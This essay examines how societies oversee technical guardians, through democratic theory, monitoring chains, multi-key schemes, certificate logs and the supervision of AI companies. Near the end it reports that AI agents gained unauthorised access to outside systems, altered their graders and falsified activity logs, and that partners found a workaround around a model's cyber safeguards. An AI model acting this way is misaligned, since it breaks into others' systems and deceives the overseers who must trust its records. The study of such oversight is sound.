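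Critics doubted that anyone could keep up the vigilance. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote in 1972 that fission was safe only if essential equipment worked, people in key positions followed their instructions, and there was no sabotage or act of God. A year later the economist Allen Kneese argued that cost-benefit analysis could not settle the matter, because the main question was whether it was moral to impose the burden on distant generations.

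Amory Lovins, who campaigned for renewable energy, objected that societies using a lot of energy were bound to be coercive and leave less room for diversity. In a 1976 review, Weinberg replied that more energy gives people more control over their time. He also asked whether anyone could ignore the carbon dioxide from the coal that Lovins was willing to burn until renewable energy took over. This objection looks much stronger now, but it doesn't address Lovins's worry about coercion.

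Nuclear energy has fallen short of its promise. In *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, a sequel published in Japanese, Weinberg (1996) reported that breeders worked, and that a French one produced 1.13 new plutonium atoms for each one it used. But they cost too much to build. He estimated that they could compete only if uranium rose from about $15 a kilogram to over $500. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the 1990s and has since fallen to around 9 per cent. Public consent was also a problem, as Weinberg had recognised in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978). American voters had rejected moratoriums on nuclear power by two to one, but he thought a main source of energy could not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it.

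The record on vigilance is mixed. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. But after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, investigators appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its technicians stayed at their posts but had to work under occupation, without the stable institutions that Weinberg had asked for.

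Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and will have to look after their waste for far longer than it used their electricity. A society that gives up nuclear power still needs specialists to guard the waste. Finland's deep repository at Onkalo is meant to stay safe after people have stopped watching it. If it works, future generations will depend much less on those specialists.

### What a guardian would have to know

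Weinberg left the decision to society, whereas a guardian would make it. Dahl argued that a guardian needs moral knowledge of which ends are good, technical knowledge of how to reach them, and virtue, the ability and will to pursue the public good. Technical training supplies only technical knowledge, and only in one field. Dahl proposed that anyone who claimed more should be tested by having to explain their policies in a dozen different areas to experts in each.

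Even in their own field, experts rely on assumptions about how the world usually works. American planners decided to put several nuclear warheads on each missile. Critics using only common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder.

Dahl's best example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people if the government does nothing. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people chose the first. But when the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, most people chose the second. This reversal was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.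 An epidemiologist can estimate the probabilities better than other people can, but knowledge of epidemiology doesn't determine whether the government should take the gamble.

As for virtue, Dahl thought Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt was fairly accurate. He observed that many authoritarian governments had called themselves guardians of the common good, but none had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them or remove the bad ones. He considered an imperfect democracy a misfortune for its people but an imperfect authoritarian regime an abomination. A cautious society should therefore prefer democracy, even if perfect guardians would rule well.

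Dahl accepted relying on experts. People who delegate authority can take it back, whereas under guardianship they give it up permanently and can regain it only by revolution. A patient who follows a doctor's advice has only delegated. OpenSSL's users have neither delegated authority nor given it up permanently, because they just installed the program, or something that contained it, and never knowingly gave anyone an authority that they could take back.

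Dahl's positive case for democracy assumes that people have equal intrinsic worth and that they should govern their own lives (Dahl, *Justificacion de la democracia*). In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he developed the second assumption into a presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. This leaves room for protecting someone who plainly can't decide, but not for ruling a parish because its residents can't read code.

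In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's claims that ordinary people know as much about moral truth as any elite, and that only the people can say who belongs to an elite. He argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people will always have more of, and he questions whether universal suffrage is justified. He is surely right that some people are wiser than others, but much of Dahl's case depends only on how hard it is to find wise rulers and control them.

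### Why experts are not bosses

David Estlund conceded even more to the supporters of guardianship. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepted that some answers to political questions are better than others, and that some people know more about them. But he denied that this knowledge gives those people a right to rule. A doctor may be right that a patient should exercise, but she can't order him to. Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that people should be in charge because they know better.

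Estlund thought that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable, or "qualified", point of view. Suppose a society gave educated people extra votes because they know more. They might also share a bias that nobody has noticed yet, perhaps because of their class or race. Estlund thought critics could reasonably object on this ground without first proving the bias. The same objection applies to rule by technical experts. The technology founders surveyed in 2017 knew a lot about business and also had unusual views about regulating it.

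Estlund's principle is open to dispute, because somebody has to decide which points of view are qualified, and a sceptic could say that this person is the real guardian. But even without the principle, it is a fallacy to infer a right to decide from competence alone. Estlund still thought competence mattered. He held that a democratic procedure must tend to make better decisions than chance would, so a public that ignored every expert and decided disastrously would lose some of its claim to obedience.

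### Choosing ends and choosing means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposed a way to use experts without making them rulers. He argued that citizens should choose society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. On Plato's ship, the passengers would choose the port and the navigator would plot the course. Citizens would then have to know much less, since a parish can decide to keep its records private without knowing anything about ciphers.

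The division between citizens choosing aims and experts choosing means is hardest to maintain when the choice of means also depends on values, as with the risk of error. Suppose citizens decide to halve infections, and either closing places of worship or tracking everyone's phone would achieve this. An epidemiologist may consider the two equally good, but one takes away a community's services and the other everyone's privacy, so citizens have reason to care which the experts choose.

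Citizens could deal with this by including trade-offs in their aims. If they say how much worse a missed outbreak is than a needless closure, a maintainer can calculate the alarm's threshold. This works for one setting, but a real system has hundreds, and citizens can't rank consequences that nobody has told them about. The person who writes the questions also has a lot of power. If a ballot offers only thresholds of 10 and 15 per cent, a community that wants 50 per cent can't vote for it.

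Christiano recognised that experts might mislead citizens or quietly pursue their own aims. In a 2012 essay, he relied partly on experts checking each other. Policy should use only theories with serious support among experts, but politicians may choose between those theories in light of citizens' aims. He also relied on what he called overlapping understanding. A bank's security engineer understands part of a cryptographer's work, a specialist journalist understands part of the engineer's, and the parish can understand the journalist. Each can catch some mistakes. Parties and interest groups can help by employing their own experts.

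These safeguards worked fairly well against Apple's plan to scan photos, because many outside specialists understood it and were free to object. They work less well where two people maintain a software library and hardly anyone else has studied it. Separating ends from means at least makes clear that those maintainers owe the public an explanation of which technical choices affect what people value.

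### When there is no time to ask

All of these procedures take time. Dahl complained in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Writers on the subject were already worried about urgency and secrecy. The extreme case is the decision to start a nuclear war. *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* (van Buuren) points out that every US president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to make that decision.

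Whether there is time to consult people depends on how fast the threat grows. Suppose consultation takes three days. If the number of people with a disease doubles every three days, there will be twice as many cases when it finishes, which might be acceptable in exchange for a decision that people support. If malicious software doubles its reach every six hours, it will double 12 times in the same period, and 10 infected computers will become about 41,000. In that case, asking everyone first amounts to deciding not to act. Bostrom expects that some threats might come with only hours or days of warning, so any system for stopping them would have to exist already.

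An example from Estlund supports emergency authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund argues that she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong of him not to consent. But her authority covers only the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive, and hardly anyone could reasonably reject its aim. Closing services over a 30 per cent chance of an outbreak is more disputed.

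People can settle much of that dispute in advance by deciding who may act, on what evidence and for how long. The time limit matters most. The community with a duty to worship together had a threshold of 50 per cent because it rated both errors at 1. If a closure lasts only two days while people consult, and the community rates the harm of a needless one at 0.1, its threshold falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. At 30 per cent, both communities would then want the closure. This assumes that a two-day closure is enough to prevent the harm while they decide what to do next. A time limit also won't satisfy people who believe nobody may ever close a service.

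Time limits on emergency power need enforcing. A Roman dictator originally held power for no more than six months, but Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a fixed limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that legislators have to renew emergency powers every two months by growing majorities, rising to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Once the threshold reached 80 per cent, just over a fifth of legislators could end an emergency that most still supported. That would protect minorities from an endless emergency, though it might end a necessary one too soon.

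Courts can sometimes give permission when there isn't time to ask everyone affected. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete backdoors that hackers had left. The FBI did not ask the owners first but tried to notify them afterwards. Microsoft had disclosed the underlying flaws about six weeks earlier, so there was time for a judge to consider the request, but not for the FBI to find every owner. The permission was narrow, and agents removed the backdoors without repairing the flaws or looking for other malicious software.

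Advance authorisation works less well against a threat that nobody foresaw. A narrow rule may not cover it, while a broad one leaves the maintainers to decide for themselves. The maintainers may also be the only people who can tell whether the conditions for acting have been met. A rule that allows closures when an estimate exceeds 50 per cent gives little protection if nobody else can check that estimate.

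Later review can correct the rules, remove those who abused their power and compensate people for losses such as a shopkeeper's trade, but it can't give a family back a funeral they missed. Reviewers can also easily judge unfairly in hindsight. If maintainers close services whenever there is a 30 per cent chance of an outbreak, about seven closures in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if every estimate was correct. Punishing maintainers for each unnecessary closure would teach them to wait too long. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision on what the maintainers knew when they made it, which requires a record that the maintainers can't rewrite. Even then, reviewers may be unable to tell a closure that prevented an outbreak from a false alarm, as with the computer repairs for the year 2000.

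By Dahl's standard, emergency authority stays delegated only as long as people can take it back. If nobody else can run the alarm, dismissing its maintainers during an outbreak would leave everyone without a working alarm. The maintainers could therefore keep their powers after the time limit because nobody dared to remove them.

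## How overseers can themselves be overseen

People who can't safely dismiss their maintainers can appoint someone to watch them, but that person may need watching too, and so may the next, without end. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on designing rules for self-interested people, discussed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). He pointed out that a society that kept adding guards would run out of people to appoint.

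Hurwicz also thought economists had made the problem look too easy. They often call an arrangement stable if nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs, but he objected that this usually counts only legal strategies. A guard who can't gain from any legal strategy may still gain from taking a bribe, so the rules need to be enforced, usually by people.

Hurwicz believed the chain of overseers could end. Some punishments need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. He thought a few officials, whom he called intervenors, refuse bribes out of conviction and have enough standing to make others behave. Ambition can also help. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation,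 probably because doing so helped their careers and protected them from blame.

Voters can also end the chain of oversight if they can dismiss a corrupt supervisor. The highest guards are then the same people whom the lowest guards protect, but they can punish only the misconduct they notice.

### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's neatest answer is to have the guards watch each other in a circle, so that none is at the top. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He said this works if being watched makes people honest. That is a strong assumption, because the guards must be able to see misconduct and must gain more by reporting it than by staying silent or sharing the proceeds.

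Suppose guard 1 faces a fine of 100 for stealing, and guard 2 would earn 60 for reporting him. If guard 1 pays 80 for guard 2's silence, both are better off by 20. The reward has to be at least 100 to prevent this bargain. But a reward that large may tempt guard 2 to invent a theft, so guard 3 has to check the accusation, and guard 2 has to face a heavy fine for lying. If caught lying, guard 2 would pay up to that fine for guard 3's silence, so guard 3 needs an even larger reward.

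Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proved that this escalation has no limit if every guard is selfish, investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal. For example, suppose an investigation costs 1 and detects half of all wrongdoing, and no reward can exceed 10. By his formula, each reward must eventually be at least 5 per cent larger than the one before, so the required reward would pass 10 within about 45 further levels. A guard who cannot be rewarded enough has no reason to investigate honestly, so the guard before him has nothing to fear from him and no reason to be honest either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier guard, and Strulovici concludes that under these assumptions no one will guard the guardians.

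Strulovici thinks a circle of guards who monitor one another is vulnerable too, because its members have indirect control over their own monitors. Guard 1 could threaten guard 3 with a bad report unless guard 3 ignores guard 2's failure to report guard 1. But the proof assumes that nobody has a conscience, and Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions need people who do. Even a few such people may deter corruption, since someone offering a bribe can't be sure who they are.

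Overseers can also be tested. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract in which, roughly, the employer sometimes secretly tells a worker to break the rules and pays the monitor for catching it. A software project could similarly plant a harmless flaw to see whether its reviewers notice, but the testers would need permission from someone in charge. In 2021 Linux's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had submitted deliberately faulty changes without asking. Strulovici adds that Rahman's method fails if the employer and the worker collude, because the monitor then depends on two people who are both hiding the truth.

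### An easier problem one level up

These results make it surprising that any institution works. In *The social leverage effect*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) argue that guarding the guards can be easier than the problem the guards were hired to solve. Japanese villages once hired a few monitors, known as detectives, to find and fine people who took too much from shared forests, where neighbours could rarely see one another. The detectives could have taken bribes, but the villagers were much more likely to notice a corrupt detective than a neighbour stealing wood.

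In the researchers' model, people behave well if they care enough about being trusted later. In the simplest case, the weight they put on the future must be at least

cost of behaving well / (chance that others see it × value of being trusted next time)

Suppose a villager gives up 0.5 by obeying the forest rules, neighbours notice a quarter of the time, and future trust is worth 1. Obeying is then worthwhile only if the villager puts a weight of at least 2 on the future, relative to the present. Nobody values the future more than the present, so reputation won't protect the forest. Now suppose a detective gives up a third as much by working honestly, and people notice three times as often. The required weight falls to about 0.22, so even fairly impatient detectives will stay honest, and their fines then give the villagers a reason to obey.

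Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, applies the idea to air travel. Supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check supervisors, and national authorities audit airlines. Each level has fewer people, whose conduct is easier to see. But the number of people matters less than how well others can see their work. Only two people maintain the Python cryptography library, yet most users can't tell whether they do it well. An overseer helps if the overseer's work is easier to judge than the maintainers'. A parish can't assess a code review, but it can see whether a promised audit appeared on time and whether the project fixed the faults the audit listed.

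Lie-Panis also accepts that institutions can only amplify cooperation that already exists. Italy created regional governments with the same powers in 1970, and those in the north generally worked much better than those in the south. He concludes that institutions "work best precisely where they're needed least". A society whose communities distrust each other may therefore have trouble copying another society's system of oversight.

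### Three keys out of five

Instead of watching one powerful person, a society can require several people to act together. Suppose a system obeys only when three of five key holders agree. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corruptible is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of something that sways all five at once, such as pressure from a shared employer or a government order. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8 per cent, and most of it comes from that common cause. Requiring five of nine holders instead would reduce the total risk only to about 2.1 per cent. Keeping the original five but cutting the chance of a common cause to 0.5 per cent would reduce the total risk to about 1.4 per cent. Making the holders more independent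 therefore reduces the risk more than adding holders does.

Key holders can also be ill, asleep or out of reach when people need them. The next table assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. It leaves out causes that could affect several holders at once.

| Keys needed | Enough holders are corruptible to misuse the system | Too few are available to use it |
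|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |

Requiring everyone's agreement almost eliminates misuse, but it makes the system useless about two times in five. Buterin's scheme of three weekly signatures has the same trade-off.

### The internet's root key

The internet uses a rule of this kind to protect one of its most important keys. When someone types a web address, the Domain Name System (DNS) finds the numerical address of the right computer. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. Each signature relies on one above it, up to a single root key. Anyone who controlled that key could make false answers look genuine to every computer that checks the signatures.

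ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a function called IANA. Verisign, an American company, manages a second key that signs the root's everyday records. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and volunteers usually meet four times a year and use the root key to approve the second key for the next three months. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that Verisign sends its request a month or two beforehand, and that outside auditors attend.

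The root key is kept inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the volunteers who attend, explains that outsiders are present so that the public has reason to trust the process. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that activating the key also depends on outsiders, since it normally takes credentials belonging to three of seven volunteers called Crypto Officers. Recovering certain backup material takes five of another seven volunteers. Slides by Ondřej Filip show two sites, in Virginia and California, each with its own seven Crypto Officers.

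On the table's assumptions, a three-of-seven rule is worse than a three-of-five rule at preventing misuse, but much better at keeping the key usable. The locked rooms, separate staff roles and video recordings offset some of the added risk of misuse. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* also lets anyone read the scripts and logs and look at the photographs.

The volunteers are fairly independent of each other. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from Trinidad and Tobago, Morocco, the Netherlands and elsewhere, so one employer or government probably couldn't sway them all. But both sites, ICANN and Verisign are in the United States, so an American government order is the most obvious thing that could affect them all at once. Some volunteers have served since 2010, so they know the procedure well but may find it awkward to accuse people they have worked with for 16 years.

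The best-known failures have kept people from using the key. In February 2020 a broken lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic prevented travel for all the volunteers at once. Some sent ICANN's staff the keys to their deposit boxes and watched by video, and the staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three. This kept the system running, but for a while insiders held the keys that were meant to make them depend on outsiders.

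Witnesses can see who used the key and whether they followed the script, but they can't easily tell whether the equipment contains a hidden fault. ICANN sometimes consults outside specialists before it makes a change. Its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) asks for comments on a plan to change the type of signature the root key uses. Most internet users won't hear about the plan, but someone who understands it can object before ICANN carries it out.

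### Certificates that anyone can look up

Website certificates had much weaker oversight. Browsers trust many organisations, called certificate authorities, to confirm who runs a website. For a long time almost any authority could issue a certificate for almost any site, so the least secure one put everybody at risk, much as the least careful supplier does in DNA screening.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on people's email, mostly in Iran, where investigators counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. DigiNotar had passed its audits. It discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public, and the news came out at the end of August after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and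 the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates and let people add entries but not change old ones. The software gives every certificate a short fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change the final fingerprint. A computer can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by checking about 30 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, and about 30 rounds reduce a billion to one.

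Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new public certificates that lack proof of logging. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A dishonest log could show its victims one list and everyone else another, but people who compared the final fingerprints would find the difference. This is close to Hurwicz's circle, because the logs expose bad certificate authorities, outsiders check the logs, and browser makers can stop trusting an authority or a log. But Google is in several of these positions at once, since it makes the most popular browser and has run some of the logs.

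In 2015, public logs of certificates revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. But the logs only help if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large security company. The authority said it had been testing its systems. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare, which runs logs itself, found out only in September 2025.

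### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a proper order and never to work otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve.

Both officers in an American missile crew must act to launch, and normally a second crew must act too. Many weapons also have electronic locks that need a code. These safeguards make a rogue launch much less likely, but an enemy attack could kill the people who hold the codes or cut them off from the crews. Feaver distinguished assertive control, which keeps the decision with civilian leaders, from delegative control, which gives commanders more freedom. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach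 him because of an attack.

People who care mostly that weapons always work when ordered may quietly weaken the safeguards. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the air force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could not delay a launch. By his account, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had ordered the locks, learned of this only decades later. The air force has denied that it ever used such a code to launch or enable the missiles. If Blair was right, the military had in effect left open a lock that civilians had added to control it, without telling them.

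Some dangerous moments have depended on one person's judgement. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a false warning of five American missiles in 1983. The chapter credits him with preventing a nuclear war. This may overstate his role, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, but he was the sort of person Hurwicz meant by an intervenor. In the United States, the two-person rules stop lower officers from acting alone, but the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and the codes help confirm only that the order is real.

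Security software presents a milder version of the dilemma. If CrowdStrike had required five independent reviewers to approve each update, one of them might well have stopped the faulty update of July 2024. But the same rule could leave customers exposed for days during a fast attack. A company could instead send each update to a few machines first, let any one reviewer halt the rollout, and require several to agree before it resumes. Halting is safe only if customers can manage without the update for a while.

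### A shield whose parts watch each other

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, wants to apply mutual oversight to threats such as engineered diseases and swarms of armed drones. In a book chapter, the institute shares Bostrom's fear of destructive individuals, but warns that a world government strong enough to stop them might destroy civilisation or attract people who want its power. It proposes instead a "multipolar active shield", a network of sensors and defensive machines that many parties run together and no single party owns.

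The sensors would collect encrypted data and reveal information only if it met conditions that everyone had agreed on in advance. The chapter compares this to a dog that barks when a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the bag. If the shield detected an attack, its machines would stop it. The parts would also monitor each other, so that if one went rogue, the others could combine against it. Foresight Institute says the parts should be mutually suspicious, so that nobody has to assume any of them is incorruptible. This design applies Hurwicz's circle to machines, and it offers more protection against abuse than Bostrom's monitoring stations.

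Such restraint can fail, as it did at America's National Security Agency. William Binney, an official there, worked on a surveillance system called ThinThread, which would have kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually chose a system without those protections.

Two of the conditions for mutual oversight are hard to meet here: the parts of the shield must be able to detect each other's misconduct, and a majority of them must not collude. Other parts could see a machine attack someone, but a leak of private data would be much harder to detect. If the shield has seven equally strong parts, any four can defeat the other three, so the oversight fails if four go rogue together. If all seven run the same software, one hidden fault could make them all go rogue at once, however many countries own them.

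Building the shield could be dangerous too. If one country seemed about to finish its part first, a rival might attack while it still could. The authors have "no simple answer" to this, and note that America and China would have to give up considerable military power for the plan to work. They also have a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. They would build it anyway, because they expect the alternative to be a surveillance system without even these internal controls. They may be right about surveillance, but that doesn't show that the shield's owners would keep watching each other after they had won.

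### Evaluators inside AI companies

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems began to accept a form of outside oversight in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised independent evaluators permanent access to as much as an employee sees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this a good step but argues that it leaves out most of what makes supervision effective. The paper compares the evaluators with bank supervisors, who don't depend on the bank for their pay, can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately block the bank's plans. As of October, the paper had found no AI company that had said who outside the company could block its plans.

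Soon afterwards, on 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, SB 315. A law can require a company to have an audit even if the company no longer wants to keep its promise, but the audit may still be weak if the company controls the auditor.

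Companies can control their oversight by choosing the auditor. A company that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one may never need to ask for a false report, because auditors who want the work will know to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor "and who pays the pension". They would have companies pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ the supervisors. This would remove each company's hold over its own supervisor, but all the supervisors would still depend on money from the same industry, so by the key-holder calculation, five of them may be little better than one.

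The auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The regulator of the Boeing 737 MAX let the manufacturer do part of the checking itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. Even a supervisor with public powers may hesitate to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Closing a major bank can cause the panic that the regulator wants to avoid. A supervisor could face a similar choice about whether to stop an AI system that defends hospitals from attack.

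Rosenbacke and colleagues would let supervisors stop very large training runs, the release of models above a stated level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. They think this could begin by contract, as American bank supervision partly did. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their joint clearing house examine members and expel those that failed. But a company facing an expensive stop might leave the contract or move its work abroad, so they expect lasting supervision to need a law. They also propose that companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may benefit from the idea.

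They accept that supervisors would need supervision too, writing that there is "no last checker, only the next one". They propose that the supervising body publish its funding, decisions and mistakes. This follows the same reasoning as the Japanese detectives, since outsiders can judge a published record more easily than they can judge an AI system.

An auditor also depends on whoever supplies the information. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that later broke into another company's systems, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider given only selected documents would probably have taken longer than these engineers, who had full access. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained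 unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evidence was already in its records, much as the false certificates had been in the public logs.

The AI systems under inspection can also interfere with the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered the program grading them and falsified logs of their activity. The researchers therefore want a separate system to record what an agent does. An auditor would need direct access to that system and a way to check that neither the company nor its agents had changed it.

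## AI cyber defence in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that such models can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave Mythos to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

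Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos, is a protective technology because its main purpose was to prevent attacks. Mythos itself is not one, since the model can do many other kinds of work. The programme's maintainers were the people at Anthropic who could change or withdraw the model. It protected nearly everyone who owns a phone or has a bank account, though few of them had any say in how the programme worked.

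### Who got the model

Anthropic chose the partners, and at first it named only the largest. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. New partners had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

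This is a sensible way to choose when one repair serves everybody. Anthropic could protect the Fort Worth diocese better by giving Mythos to Linux's maintainers than by giving it to the diocese. But the approach favours software used everywhere. No EU country has 100 million inhabitants, so a program that runs one country's hospitals could be vital there and still fall well below that figure.

Confidentiality terms initially limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, Anthropic announced that partners could share their findings with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Some secrecy was necessary while the flaws were unrepaired. Anthropic published only a fingerprint of the details for many of them, which stops it from inventing a discovery afterwards. Until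 it releases the details, outsiders can't tell whether a fingerprint stands for a serious flaw or a trivial one.

### What Mythos found

Anthropic's first examples included a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 22 May, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

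Those numbers came from a company describing its own product and from partners using it for free. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is a more independent source. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that AISI's tests pointed to a significant leap over earlier models, but that AISI couldn't say with certainty whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. This result is good evidence because Mozilla's engineers had to find each flaw convincing enough to change their code.

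Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. About 9 per cent were therefore false alarms, and another 28 per cent were real but less serious than rated.

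Anthropic calculated that the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This assumes that the unchecked reports are as reliable as the checked ones, which may be wrong if the firms checked the most promising reports first. The firms also work with Anthropic, so their findings are less independent than a public audit would be.

The third premise, that the protected cannot judge their maintainers, is only partly true here. A specialist can reproduce a reported flaw without knowing how Mythos found it, which makes this work easier to check than a code review at OpenSSL. But nobody can count the flaws the model missed. A long list of repairs also doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws. The best evidence Anthropic offered of prevented harm was an anecdote about a bank that used Mythos to stop a fraudulent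 $1.5 million transfer.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which had added safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

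The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. American companies using Mythos 5 to defend themselves also lost access.

The administration and the company disagree about what prompted the order. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said another company had claimed it could get round the model's safeguards. The official said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The other company was Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that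 Amazon and five others had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full abilities in Fable.

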